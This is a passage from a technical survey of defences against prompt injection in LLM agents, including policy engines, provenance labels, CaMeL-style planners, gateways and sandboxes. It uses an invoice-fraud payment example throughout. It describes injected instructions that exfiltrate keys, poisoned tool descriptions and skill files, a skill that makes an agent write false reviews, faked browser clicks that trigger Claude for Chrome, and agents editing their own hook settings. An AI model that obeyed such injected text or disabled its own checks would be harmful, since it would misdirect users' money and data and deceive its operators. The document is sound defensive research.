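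A tool vendor could also ship rules. Company D knows which arguments of its payment tool move money, and it can set a payment ceiling for all its customers. But it does not have E's supplier register, and a dishonest vendor could ship rules that permit too much. ToolFence guards against misleading information from vendors by keeping two descriptions of every tool. The agent receives the vendor's text, while the model that writes the rules receives only a version the operator has reviewed.

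A model can read the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, and list the permissions the task needs. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines rules of this kind with fixed rules set by the operator. The fixed rules block, for example, access to stored passwords and keys, and no later rule can override them. The agent's own model then drafts lists of commands, file locations and network addresses to allow or block, and the user can edit the draft. ClawGuard refuses a call if any part of it is on a block list, lets it run if every part is on an allow list, and otherwise refers it to the user.

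In one worked example, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts. The rules allow the blog's address, a reports folder, and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. ClawGuard refuses the resulting command under both sets of rules, because the task rules forbid shell commands and the fixed rules forbid access to the key. ClawGuard would do less for E, because its rules cover commands, files and network addresses, so a payment to the wrong account could pass once the payment tool was on the allow list.

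Sometimes an agent can find out what a task requires only while doing it. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. After each tool result, a model proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, then checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. Progent applies stricter rules at once and sends looser ones for approval.

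In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that attacks in those tests succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

### Results beyond injected text

Two of the studies also cover attacks that do not arrive in an ordinary tool result. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks and ran PromptArmor, the filter that deletes suspicious passages, on the same cases. With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, they found these percentages:

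| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptArmor | Attack success, ToolFence | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
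| AgentLAB | Several records over a long task | 76.3 | 60.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

The filter and the policy engine are nearly equal on AgentDojo but differ on the other three, where the attacker's text may never pass through the filter or may look harmless one piece at a time. ToolFence was also fairly quick, averaging 10.3 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence.

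The AgentLAB result is the most worrying. An automated attacker had refined the attack texts against a different model, and Li and colleagues replayed them unchanged against ToolFence. The attacks still succeeded in 29.4% of cases. Attacks adapted to ToolFence would presumably succeed more often.

Zhao and colleagues ran ClawGuard with five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the agent framework OpenClaw. Without any added defence, these models stopped at least 92.78% of attacks that used ordinary injected text. They write that ClawGuard raised this to 100% for all five models on three benchmarks, but in their detailed results for one benchmark, the rate was 99.08% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 99.82% for Qwen3.5.

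Attacks in tool descriptions and skill files were much more effective. A skill file contains instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, so commands inside it look normal. On average, the undefended models stopped 62.10% of the tool-description attacks in MCPTox and 56.67% of those in skill files. ClawGuard raised these figures to 89.50% and 86.67%.

Some of the remaining attacks did not require a forbidden tool call. One skill file told the agent to skip its review of any website about sustainable energy and give the site a high score. The agent only had to write a false assessment, and rules about tool calls do not cover what an agent writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent. In E's office, a misled assistant could obey every payment rule and still tell the accounts manager that the supplier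 had confirmed its new account.

### What goes wrong when a model writes the rules

Ordinary code applies a rule the same way every time, but the rule itself may be wrong. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example of a policy that a model wrote for the request to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send a message if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". In its explanation, the model wrote that the recipient must be a user on the work email list, but the rule checks only that the address contains "@work.com".

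The rule is looser than the explanation. It accepts any address at work.com, on the list or not, and would also accept eve@work.com.example because it only searches for that string. It is also too strict in one way, because it blocks an urgent reply if the subject line lacks the word "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that rules and explanations match. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that handwritten rules have errors too. However, people write them less often and can test them before use.

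A model that reads no outside text also lacks information it may need to write the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca cannot predict which actions to allow when a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Likewise, a model that sees only the request to pay the invoices that are due could write a rule that permits payments to any account or to none. To limit payments to the right accounts, it would also need E's supplier register, and someone at E would have to decide that the register was trustworthy.

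ToolFence and Progent fill such gaps by extending the rules during the task. When Li and colleagues switched extensions off on Agent Security Bench, utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. But by the time the rules are extended, the agent has read outside text, which may be hostile. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that Progent's updates could loosen its limits for this reason. The solver addresses this risk only when a person reviews each looser rule, and a deployer can instead set Progent to approve all of them automatically.

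In ToolFence, a separate model decides whether to grant a missing permission. Li and colleagues call this a weak point because an attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the model may then grant too much permission.

The quality of the rules also depends on the model, because ClawGuard has the agent's own model draft them. When Zhao and colleagues refused every request for approval, agents running on GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of their usefulness and those on DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. The researchers think the stronger models probably wrote more precise rules.

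### Asking a person

Conseca, Progent and ClawGuard can all hand a decision to a person, and E's policy does so for every new account. To decide well, the accounts manager needs to see the new account number, the one in E's register and the sender's full address. A box that reads only "Allow payment?" would be nearly useless. The engine should take these details from the tool call and E's records, not from the assistant's summary, because the email may have misled the assistant.

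When ClawGuard holds a call for the user's approval, it puts the call in a queue and pauses the agent. It blocks the call if the user does not answer within a set time. Users can also review ClawGuard's draft rules before the task starts, and a developer can have Conseca ask for approval of its rules in the same way. Reviewing the rules first means fewer interruptions later, but few employees would notice that a rule accepted eve@work.com.example, which is not a work.com address.

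Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve calls without looking at them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept the vast majority of permission prompts, according to a March 2026 Anthropic article cited by Li and colleagues. That is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, because most of the calls may have been harmless. A better test would mix harmful calls into ordinary work and count how many of them people catch.

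ClawGuard's security tests do not measure the effect of mistaken approvals, because the software refused every request for approval, as a perfectly cautious user would. In separate tests without attacks, agents kept 87.4% of their usefulness when the software refused all requests and 95.1% when it allowed up to three approvals per task. On web tasks the figures were 78.5% and 91.7%. An organisation that wants the higher usefulness has to let people approve calls, and some of those approvals will be mistakes.

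### Clicks that no person made

An approval also has to come from a person. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, can act on websites where the user is logged in. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that any other browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude for Chrome instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside scripts to nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

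In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another firm, Manifold Security, had found a flaw in Claude for Chrome. The extension started a preset task when it detected a click on a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a user or a script, but the extension did not check the mark. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore create the button, choose a task and fake the click in six lines of code.

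The fake click started a task, but by default the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read any mail. For users who had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. It also found that a setting in the address of the extension's side panel could turn off all permission checks, although only the extension could create such an address at the time.

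Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the fake clicks under LayerX's report, which "remains open pending a complete fix." Anthropic argued that, in the side panel problem, the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked the earlier report as resolved before 9 June. The outlet then unpacked the 7 July version and found both faults still there. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quotes a statement from Manifold: "The code is unchanged in the latest version." As of 14 July, Anthropic had released no patch and had not responded publicly. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension left beta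 in late August.

In its reply about the clicks, Anthropic accepted that there was a fault, so the dispute was mostly about whether it had been fixed. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects clicks from scripts. That would close this route, but an extension that can control a page may have others.

In a case from November 2026, malicious browser extensions could themselves approve prompts through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program (The Hacker News, *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code*, 2026). Weizman explains in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension could then run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed into the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design.

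E could avoid this kind of attack by having the accounts manager approve new payees in company D's phone app, where neither the assistant nor a browser extension can press the button. The app would show the amount and the account number but not the email, which D never receives, so the manager would have to look up the supplier's details separately.

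## Tracking where data came from before it can trigger an action

E's supplier register protects the payment tool because no email can change the register. Company A could generalise this protection by having its software record where every piece of data came from. The assistant could then read the fraudster's email but could not pay the account named in it. Security engineers call this method information-flow control and used it in ordinary software long before language models existed. Each value has a provenance label, a value made from several others gets their combined labels, and a sensitive tool rejects arguments whose labels its policy does not accept.

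### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft prototype that gives each value a label with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the value. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the combination rule compactly. If a program or a model produces a value z from x and y, then

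ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. For integrity, joining trusted (T) and untrusted (U) gives T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both labels allow. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

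The same rule covers text that a language model writes. Software cannot easily tell which part of the input shaped a model's answer, so FIDES labels the answer with the join of the labels on everything the model read.

Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares labels with the tool's policy. A call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ goes ahead only if

ℓ(f) ⊑ π(f) and ℓ(aᵢ) ⊑ πᵢ for every i.

Here ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", and ℓ(f) is the label of everything the model had read when it chose the tool. The labels π(f) and πᵢ are the most restrictive that the policy permits for the choice of tool and for each argument.

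### The account number on its way to the payment tool

Suppose E's policy says that the account in a payment must be trusted. The number in the invoice email then travels as follows:

| Step | Data | Integrity label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | T | An employee of E typed it |
| 2 | The text of the email | U | Anyone can write to E's mailbox |
| 3 | The account number that a model extracts | T ⊔ U = U | The model read the request and the email |
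| 4 | The account in the proposed payment | U | The policy requires T, so the code refuses the call |

The code blocks the payment however the email is worded and whether or not any model flags it as suspicious. But the printer's genuine account number also arrives by email, so the code blocks that payment too.

A's program could instead take only the supplier's name from the email and look up the account in E's register. A strict application of the rule would still label the result U, because the email determined which entry the program looked up. FIDES addresses this by also recording how much information a value can carry. A yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, leaves little room for an attack, so a policy may accept it from an untrusted source. If E accepted supplier names only as choices from its register, the fraudster could at most cause a payment to one of E's real suppliers.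 The amount would still come from the email, so E would still need its daily limit.

### One model plans and another reads

In the trace above, the model that read the email also proposed the payment, so the email may have influenced the decision to pay. If the policy requires that decision to be trusted as well, the code must refuse every later payment in the session, including rent to an account that the employee typed in.

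*APPA* (2026) gives a formula for this build-up. A session starts with readers R₀ and trust level t₀, and each action i adds data with readers Aᵢ and trust level rᵢ. After n actions the session's label is

(R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, min(t₀, r₁, …, rₙ)).

Under this rule, the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the trust level can only fall, so an agent in a long session gradually loses permission to take any consequential action.

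*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads text from outside sources, such as emails. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between the two models and stores the text in variables, so the planning model receives a name such as EMAIL_1 instead of the email itself. The planning model can request a summary of EMAIL_1 and have it sent to a manager without reading the email or the summary.

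FIDES follows this pattern but hides only data that would make the session's label more restrictive. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed with no attack present:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One model, labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
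| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The split recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where many tools may run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o had trouble handling the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's score in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

With the checks on, none of the attacks truly succeeded, compared with 152 successes against the undefended agent. This result depends on accurate labels, which Costa and colleagues supplied by marking as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attacker writes to. A company would have to work out for itself which fields attackers can write to.

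Without labels, the two-model pattern would not protect E. The quarantined model would extract the fraudster's account number, the program would store it as ACCOUNT_1, and the planning model would order a payment to ACCOUNT_1, as the employee had asked. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and praised CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, for addressing it.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

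CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", appeared in March 2025. It converts the user's request into steps in a Python-like language and checks the data going into and out of each step. For E's request, the program could look like this:

```
messages = search_mail("invoices due today")
for message in messages:
    bill = read("Find the account number and the amount", message)
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
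```

The system would handle the invoice email in five steps:

1. **Plan.** The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole program. It has read no email at this point.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line. It sends the search to C's server and stores the messages.
3. **Label.** The interpreter attaches a record of the source to each value. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, though they are not the access tokens that Hardy proposed.
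4. **Read.** The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount from the message. It cannot call tools, and both values keep the email as a source.
5. **Check.** Before the payment, the interpreter compares the labels of both arguments with E's policy. The account number comes from an email, so the interpreter stops the call.

If the email also told the assistant to forward E's supplier list, the assistant would not do it, because no line of the program forwards anything. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return. In FIDES, by contrast, the planning model may open a variable and read the text inside, but doing so puts a more restrictive label on the rest of the session.

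### What the guarantee covers

Text that arrives during a task cannot add a tool call to CaMeL's program, and a value cannot fill a protected argument if the policy rejects its source. Both protections hold however the attack is worded, because neither relies on a model recognising it. Lim and colleagues note that CaMeL's strict policy also withstood Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks, which contain no command and defeated most other defences.

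The guarantee has conditions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools themselves are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues also assume that the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A misleading description from C or D would reach the planning model in step 1, before any label could protect it. The guarantee also requires someone to assign the labels and write the policies correctly.

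The guarantee does not cover false facts in text. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. No tool call changes, so no policy check fails, and the user receives the empty summary. In E's office, an employee might copy the fraudster's account number from the assistant's answer into a new request, where it would be labeled T.

An observer can also learn something from which calls the agent makes. If a program pays a supplier only when a confidential email confirms delivery, D can infer from the payment that the confirmation arrived. The property that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES, called explicit secrecy, allows this. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence of calls, and let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of stored data whose public parts are identical, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Then

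d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Secret data cannot change anything public for a given sequence of tool calls, but it may still influence which sequence the agent follows. Preventing that influence would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

### CaMeL's scores and costs

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own filters on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they took its scores from the CaMeL paper. They present the token counts and running times as their own measurements.

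| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | Origin of CaMeL's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 83.02% | 53.60% | Published earlier |
| Utility under attack | 50.01% | 54.50% | Published earlier |
| Attack success rate | 57.69% | 0.00% | Published earlier |
| Input tokens, median task | 2,004 | 3,643 | Measured afresh |
| Input tokens, average task | 3,764 | 13,463 | Measured afresh |
| Output tokens, median task | 271 | 585 | Measured afresh |

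The apparent 29-point loss in benign utility is best read as a rough estimate, because it compares a published score, which has a margin of 9.9 points either way, with a new baseline. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that CaMeL needs 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent for the median task, but their own counts give a factor of 1.8 for the median and 3.6 for the average.

On the banking and Slack tasks under attack, CaMeL took a total of 8,417 seconds. The Sanitizer, the filter that rewrites tool results, took 3,348 seconds alone and 5,641 with the Minimizer. Without attacks, CaMeL took 839 seconds, the Sanitizer alone took 700, and the two filters together took 1,195. CaMeL also requires more engineering, because it needs its own interpreter and policies written for each field of business.

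CaMeL does much worse when the agent has to discover the task as it goes. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, whose tasks require new plans along the way, and it completed none of them.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like CaMeL because it counts a task as failed if the policy blocks a single step, while the undefended agent acts as though a person had approved everything. Since real products often ask for approval before any consequential action, the researchers count how many tasks an agent completes with at most k human decisions, and how many decisions it needs in total. By these measures, even simple label tracking cut the number of decisions on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

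Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It also reduced the number of decisions by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from U to T. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. For E this would be convenient but risky, since endorsing the fraudster's email by mistake would clear every payment it requested.

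### IPIGuard fixes the tools in advance

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of planning before reading but drops the labels. Its planning model draws a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow shows that one call needs the result of another. The model marks arguments as unknown if their values aren't available yet. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in these arguments from earlier results.

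Two additions make this rigid plan more useful. First, the agent may insert calls during the task if they only read data, so it can open a document that an email mentions. Second, when a tool result contains an instruction, the agent can propose a separate call to carry it out. IPIGuard doesn't run this call but returns a fake confirmation, so the model treats the instruction as done and goes back to the user's task.

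With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, IPIGuard kept benign utility at 67.01%, against 68.04% with no defence. It cut the attack success rate, averaged over four standard attacks, from 13.16% to 0.69%. Input tokens per task rose from 6,165 to 14,605, and time per task roughly doubled, from 7.1 to 13.9 seconds. When An and colleagues removed both additions, benign utility dropped to 52.58%. The bare plan provides most of the security, but it needs the additions to recover most of the utility it loses.

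The attacks all used fixed wordings. The design also has a gap that matters for E. The plan would include a payment with the account number unknown, and the agent would fill in the number from the email. The fake confirmation would not help, because an invoice can state the wrong account without giving any instruction. An and colleagues also treat visits to an attacker's website as harmless because such visits only read data, but the web address itself can carry stolen data to the site's owner.

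### ROPE chooses acceptable sources for each task

CaMeL's policies treat a source the same way in every task. In ROPE, Ma and colleagues let the user's request determine which sources may supply each sensitive argument. They recognise three:

- the request itself and the user's own identity
- content from a sender or service that the user named, if the platform has verified where it came from
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as past payments

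Before the task starts, a language model called the router picks a rule for each sensitive argument. It reads the request and a reviewed table of default rules, but no outside text. During the task, ordinary code allows a tool call only if each value covered by a rule appears, complete and unaltered, in an accepted source. The agent can still change its plan.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this means a value that appears only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument restricted by source, and rewording the attack never changes the verdict on a given value. The proof also requires the same check on anything the agent writes into trusted records. Otherwise a fraudster could have the assistant add an account to E's register and then request the payment.

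On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. With no attack present, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defence. Among the other designs with low attack success, the best completed 18.3%. Attacks refined automatically against ROPE made almost no difference. The results depend heavily on which model is used as the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. With three cheaper models, the completion rate fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule brought attack success to zero but reduced task completion further.

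Across all models and both benchmarks, 51 standard attacks got through. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In the remaining seven, the request left a sensitive value entirely to outside text.

One of the tasks that failed without an attacker closely resembles E's problem. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The company's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment, just as it would have if a fraudster had replaced the number. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked a call, 83 failed for this kind of reason. E's employee could avoid the refusal by naming the supplier in the request, if the mail system verified the sender. But a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would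 also pass this check.

### SPILLWAY relies on the fields that tools return

SPILLWAY, the design by Lim and colleagues whose text filter is described above, has no router. It relies on the structured data that many tools return. An email's sender, for example, has its own field, while an injected instruction is usually in free text such as the message body. SPILLWAY keeps an index of the identities it finds in the structured fields that read-only tools return.

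When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code checks each recipient or account. It accepts any that the user named, and any in the index that don't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover other cases, such as a contact whom the user described indirectly. SPILLWAY's language model can overrule a refusal only if it finds both that the request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content.

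Across three models and four AgentDojo task areas, agents using SPILLWAY completed an average of 52.2% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 54.0% for undefended agents. Under attack, they completed 47.4%, compared with 41.7% for undefended agents. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task.

Lim and colleagues also compared SPILLWAY with ROPE on seven sets of tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent and Claude Opus 4.8 as ROPE's router. The agent completed more tasks under attack with SPILLWAY, averaging 61.2% against 53.0% with ROPE on AgentDojo and 44.8% against 38.5% on AgentDyn. No attack redirected an action under SPILLWAY, while ROPE let some through in three of the seven sets. Lim and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of about 1.8% for ROPE on AgentDyn, six times the rate Ma and colleagues report. The two teams evidently ran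 or scored the tests differently, and each found that its own design performed best.

The fraudster's account number is in the body of the email, so it would not enter SPILLWAY's index. But suppose E added a tool that scans attached invoices and returns the number in a field called "recipient". If the number appeared nowhere in the free text, the code would accept it as an identity from a trusted tool. Lim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a tool provider never puts an attacker's values into such fields, but an invoice scanner working as intended would put them there.

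### Why labels disappear between companies

All of these designs keep their labels inside one program. When A's assistant calls a tool at another company, it sends the values without the labels. Suppose the assistant saves the supplier's new details as a draft in the list of payees that D keeps for E. D stores the details but has nowhere to record that they came from a stranger's email. A month later another agent reads the list, and E's policy treats its contents as trusted because the list belongs to E. The details that A's program had marked as untrusted now count as trusted without anyone having decided to trust them.

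Data can lose its label even within one system. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes HCP, a test system that checks a label when the agent passes on a protected reference to the data. By default, once the agent has read the data as ordinary text, it can copy that text into another call without the label. A stricter setting never shows the agent the text, which prevents this only if the agent can't get the same text elsewhere.

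Information about origin also gets lost before a message reaches the agent. C's mail system may have verified the sender's address, but if its tool returns only text, A cannot tell a verified address from one that the fraudster typed. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) describes the same gap between the network's checks on delivery and the agent's later use of a message. ROPE needs verified origins to work, and Ma and colleagues concede that platforms supply them inconsistently.

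MCP offers little help so far. According to a March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or deals with outside parties. The hints describe the tool in general, so they are the same whether an email comes from the printer or a fraudster. Clients must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Vendors may add their own fields, but ordinary clients will ignore any they don't recognize. A proposal by GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026.

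Even with an agreed format, A would still have to trust other companies' labels. C might mark a message as "trusted" because it passed a spam filter, while under E's policy "trusted" means that a known supplier wrote it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making labels compulsory in MCP and suggests that businesses accept only trusted vendors or certified labels.

A prototype in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) shows that labels can survive storage when one system controls that storage. In one test, a tool stored a personnel record and a later call retrieved it using only public inputs. The record came back with its original label, and a policy engine blocked it from going to a public destination.

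Secrets can also cross company boundaries with no attacker involved. *MCPHunt* (2026) reports on 147 tasks in which five models moved data between tool servers. Passwords and keys ended up in systems outside their original access controls because the agents copied what they were told to copy. A label listing who may read the data could have prevented this, but only if it had been copied with the data.

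Until other companies supply labels that A can rely on, it is safest for A to treat everything from C and D as untrusted. That includes D's list of payees, so E's staff would have to approve every payment to an account taken from that list.

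## Where the layer runs and what it can see

Labels and payment rules protect E only if every payment passes through the code that applies them. If the assistant can also run scripts or open web pages, it may be able to pay through D's website without calling the payment tool. Where a mediation layer runs determines whether it covers that route, what information it has, and how easily a misled agent could switch it off.

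### The test for a security monitor

The classic test for such a layer comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more. Much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a single mistake could give a hostile user control of the machine. Anderson proposed a small component called a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with what the program's user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

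- No user or program can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it for every access, including the operating system's own.
- It is small enough for people to test, exhaustively if necessary.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the requirement to check every access "complete mediation." They write that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing an earlier verdict because the user's authority may have changed. The code's size also matters, they explain, because someone has to read it line by line to find mistakes that open unwanted paths. These mistakes cause no trouble in normal use because nobody normally tries those paths.

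A filter built on a language model is too large to verify, since nobody can check the model's response to every text an attacker might write. E's payment policy is a few lines long, so one person can check it, but the engine that applies it needs checking too.

A layer could pass Anderson's test and still let the fraud through, because a reference monitor checks whether the user has authority for an action, and E has given the assistant authority to pay invoices. The layer needs more information to tell the fraudster's account from the printer's, such as E's supplier register or the source of the account number.

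### Five places for the check

A mediation layer can run in the model provider's service, in a hook inside the agent program, in a gateway, in a sandbox around the agent's process, or in the tool itself. The table applies the invoice example to each position. "Credentials" are the secrets, such as access tokens, that prove to C and D that a call comes from E's account.

| Position | Operator | Has the employee's request? | Has the arguments? | Has the results? | What goes round it | Where the tool credentials are |
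|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's service | B | Yes | Yes, as proposed | Yes, once A sends them | Whatever A's program, scripts or local servers do without the model | Usually with A; with B if B's service makes the calls |
| Hook in the agent program | A, perhaps with rules from E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whatever a script or local server does after it has started | In A's program or its settings |
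| Gateway | E or a supplier | Only if A sends it | Yes | Yes | Local servers that A starts directly, shell commands, direct web requests | In the gateway |
| Sandbox | A or E, whoever runs the machine | No | Only files, programs and network addresses | No | Whatever happens on remote servers that the sandbox lets the agent contact | Outside the sandbox, if E or A keeps them there |
| Tool's own check | C or D | No | Yes | Yes, its own | Actions through any other service | The vendor checks them; A or the gateway stores them |

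B's service receives the whole conversation, so it could compare a proposed payment with the employee's request. But B can reliably stop a call only when its own service makes it, as with Anthropic's MCP connector. E can't inspect B's software, so E would have to take B's word that the check works and that nobody can tamper with it.

### Hooks and their blind spot

A hook is code that A's program runs before or after each tool call. CaMeL, ROPE and similar designs suit this position because A's program has the request, arguments, results and provenance labels. A layer running anywhere else has the labels only if A passes them on.

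The hook is easier to tamper with than a check on another machine. If the assistant is allowed to edit files, an injected instruction could make it change the hook's settings. A hostile local tool server could also change those settings unless A confines it.

A hook also cannot track what a command does once it has started. If the assistant proposes to run a script called `pay_all`, the hook can allow or refuse the script, and might read it first, but it cannot control the web requests that the script then sends.

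### Gateways and the calls that miss them

A gateway is a separate program, often on another machine, and the agent connects to it as though it were a tool server. It can handle each call in five steps:

1. Check the credential that the agent presents.
2. Apply E's rules to the tool and its arguments.
3. Add the credential for D's server and forward the call.
4. Return the result, perhaps after filtering it.
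5. Record the exchange in a log.

If the gateway runs on another machine, the assistant can't change the gateway's settings by editing local files. E can also put agents from several suppliers behind one gateway, with one set of rules and one log. But the gateway receives tool calls and not the conversation. It could look up the fraudster's account in E's register, but it could not check whether the employee had asked for a payment.

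A gateway is also well suited to catching altered tool descriptions. It could store the approved version of each description and block any tool whose description no longer matches.

A gateway alone doesn't meet the requirement to check every access. Messages between A's program and a local tool server normally don't cross the network, and shell commands and direct web requests don't use MCP. E would have to block these routes another way.

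### Sandboxes

A sandbox can block them, because it restricts the agent's process and every program it starts. If the sandbox allows network connections only to the gateway, `pay_all` can't reach D's website directly. Local tool servers need sandboxing too. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises clients to run these servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network.

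A payment to the printer and a payment to the fraudster both go to the same network address, so the sandbox must allow both or block both. A gateway complements the sandbox by checking the arguments of each call, while the sandbox forces traffic through the gateway.

Isolation also helps when nobody is attacking. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires, primarily because this limits the damage from accidents and errors. If the assistant misread a request and started deleting files, for example, a sandbox would confine the loss to the folders the assistant is allowed to change.

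### The tool's own check

Every payment through D reaches D's server, whichever program sent it, so a spending limit there holds even if the assistant ignores its instructions and someone has misconfigured the gateway. The assistant also can't edit D's software. For payments through D, this position comes closest to meeting Anderson's first two conditions, although E can't verify D's code.

D's main handicap is that it has neither the email nor the employee's request, and it may not know which employee made the request. Before the July revision, Schneider noted in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server. The revised protocol asks clients to identify themselves in each request, but this identifies only the software. D can learn the person's identity from an access token if each employee has their own. If a gateway uses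 one token for the whole office, D cannot tell an intern's payment from the accounts manager's.

Some tools may not check their callers at all. The specification recommends authentication for remote servers but does not require it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the security firm Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April. The figure doesn't show how many lacked authentication.

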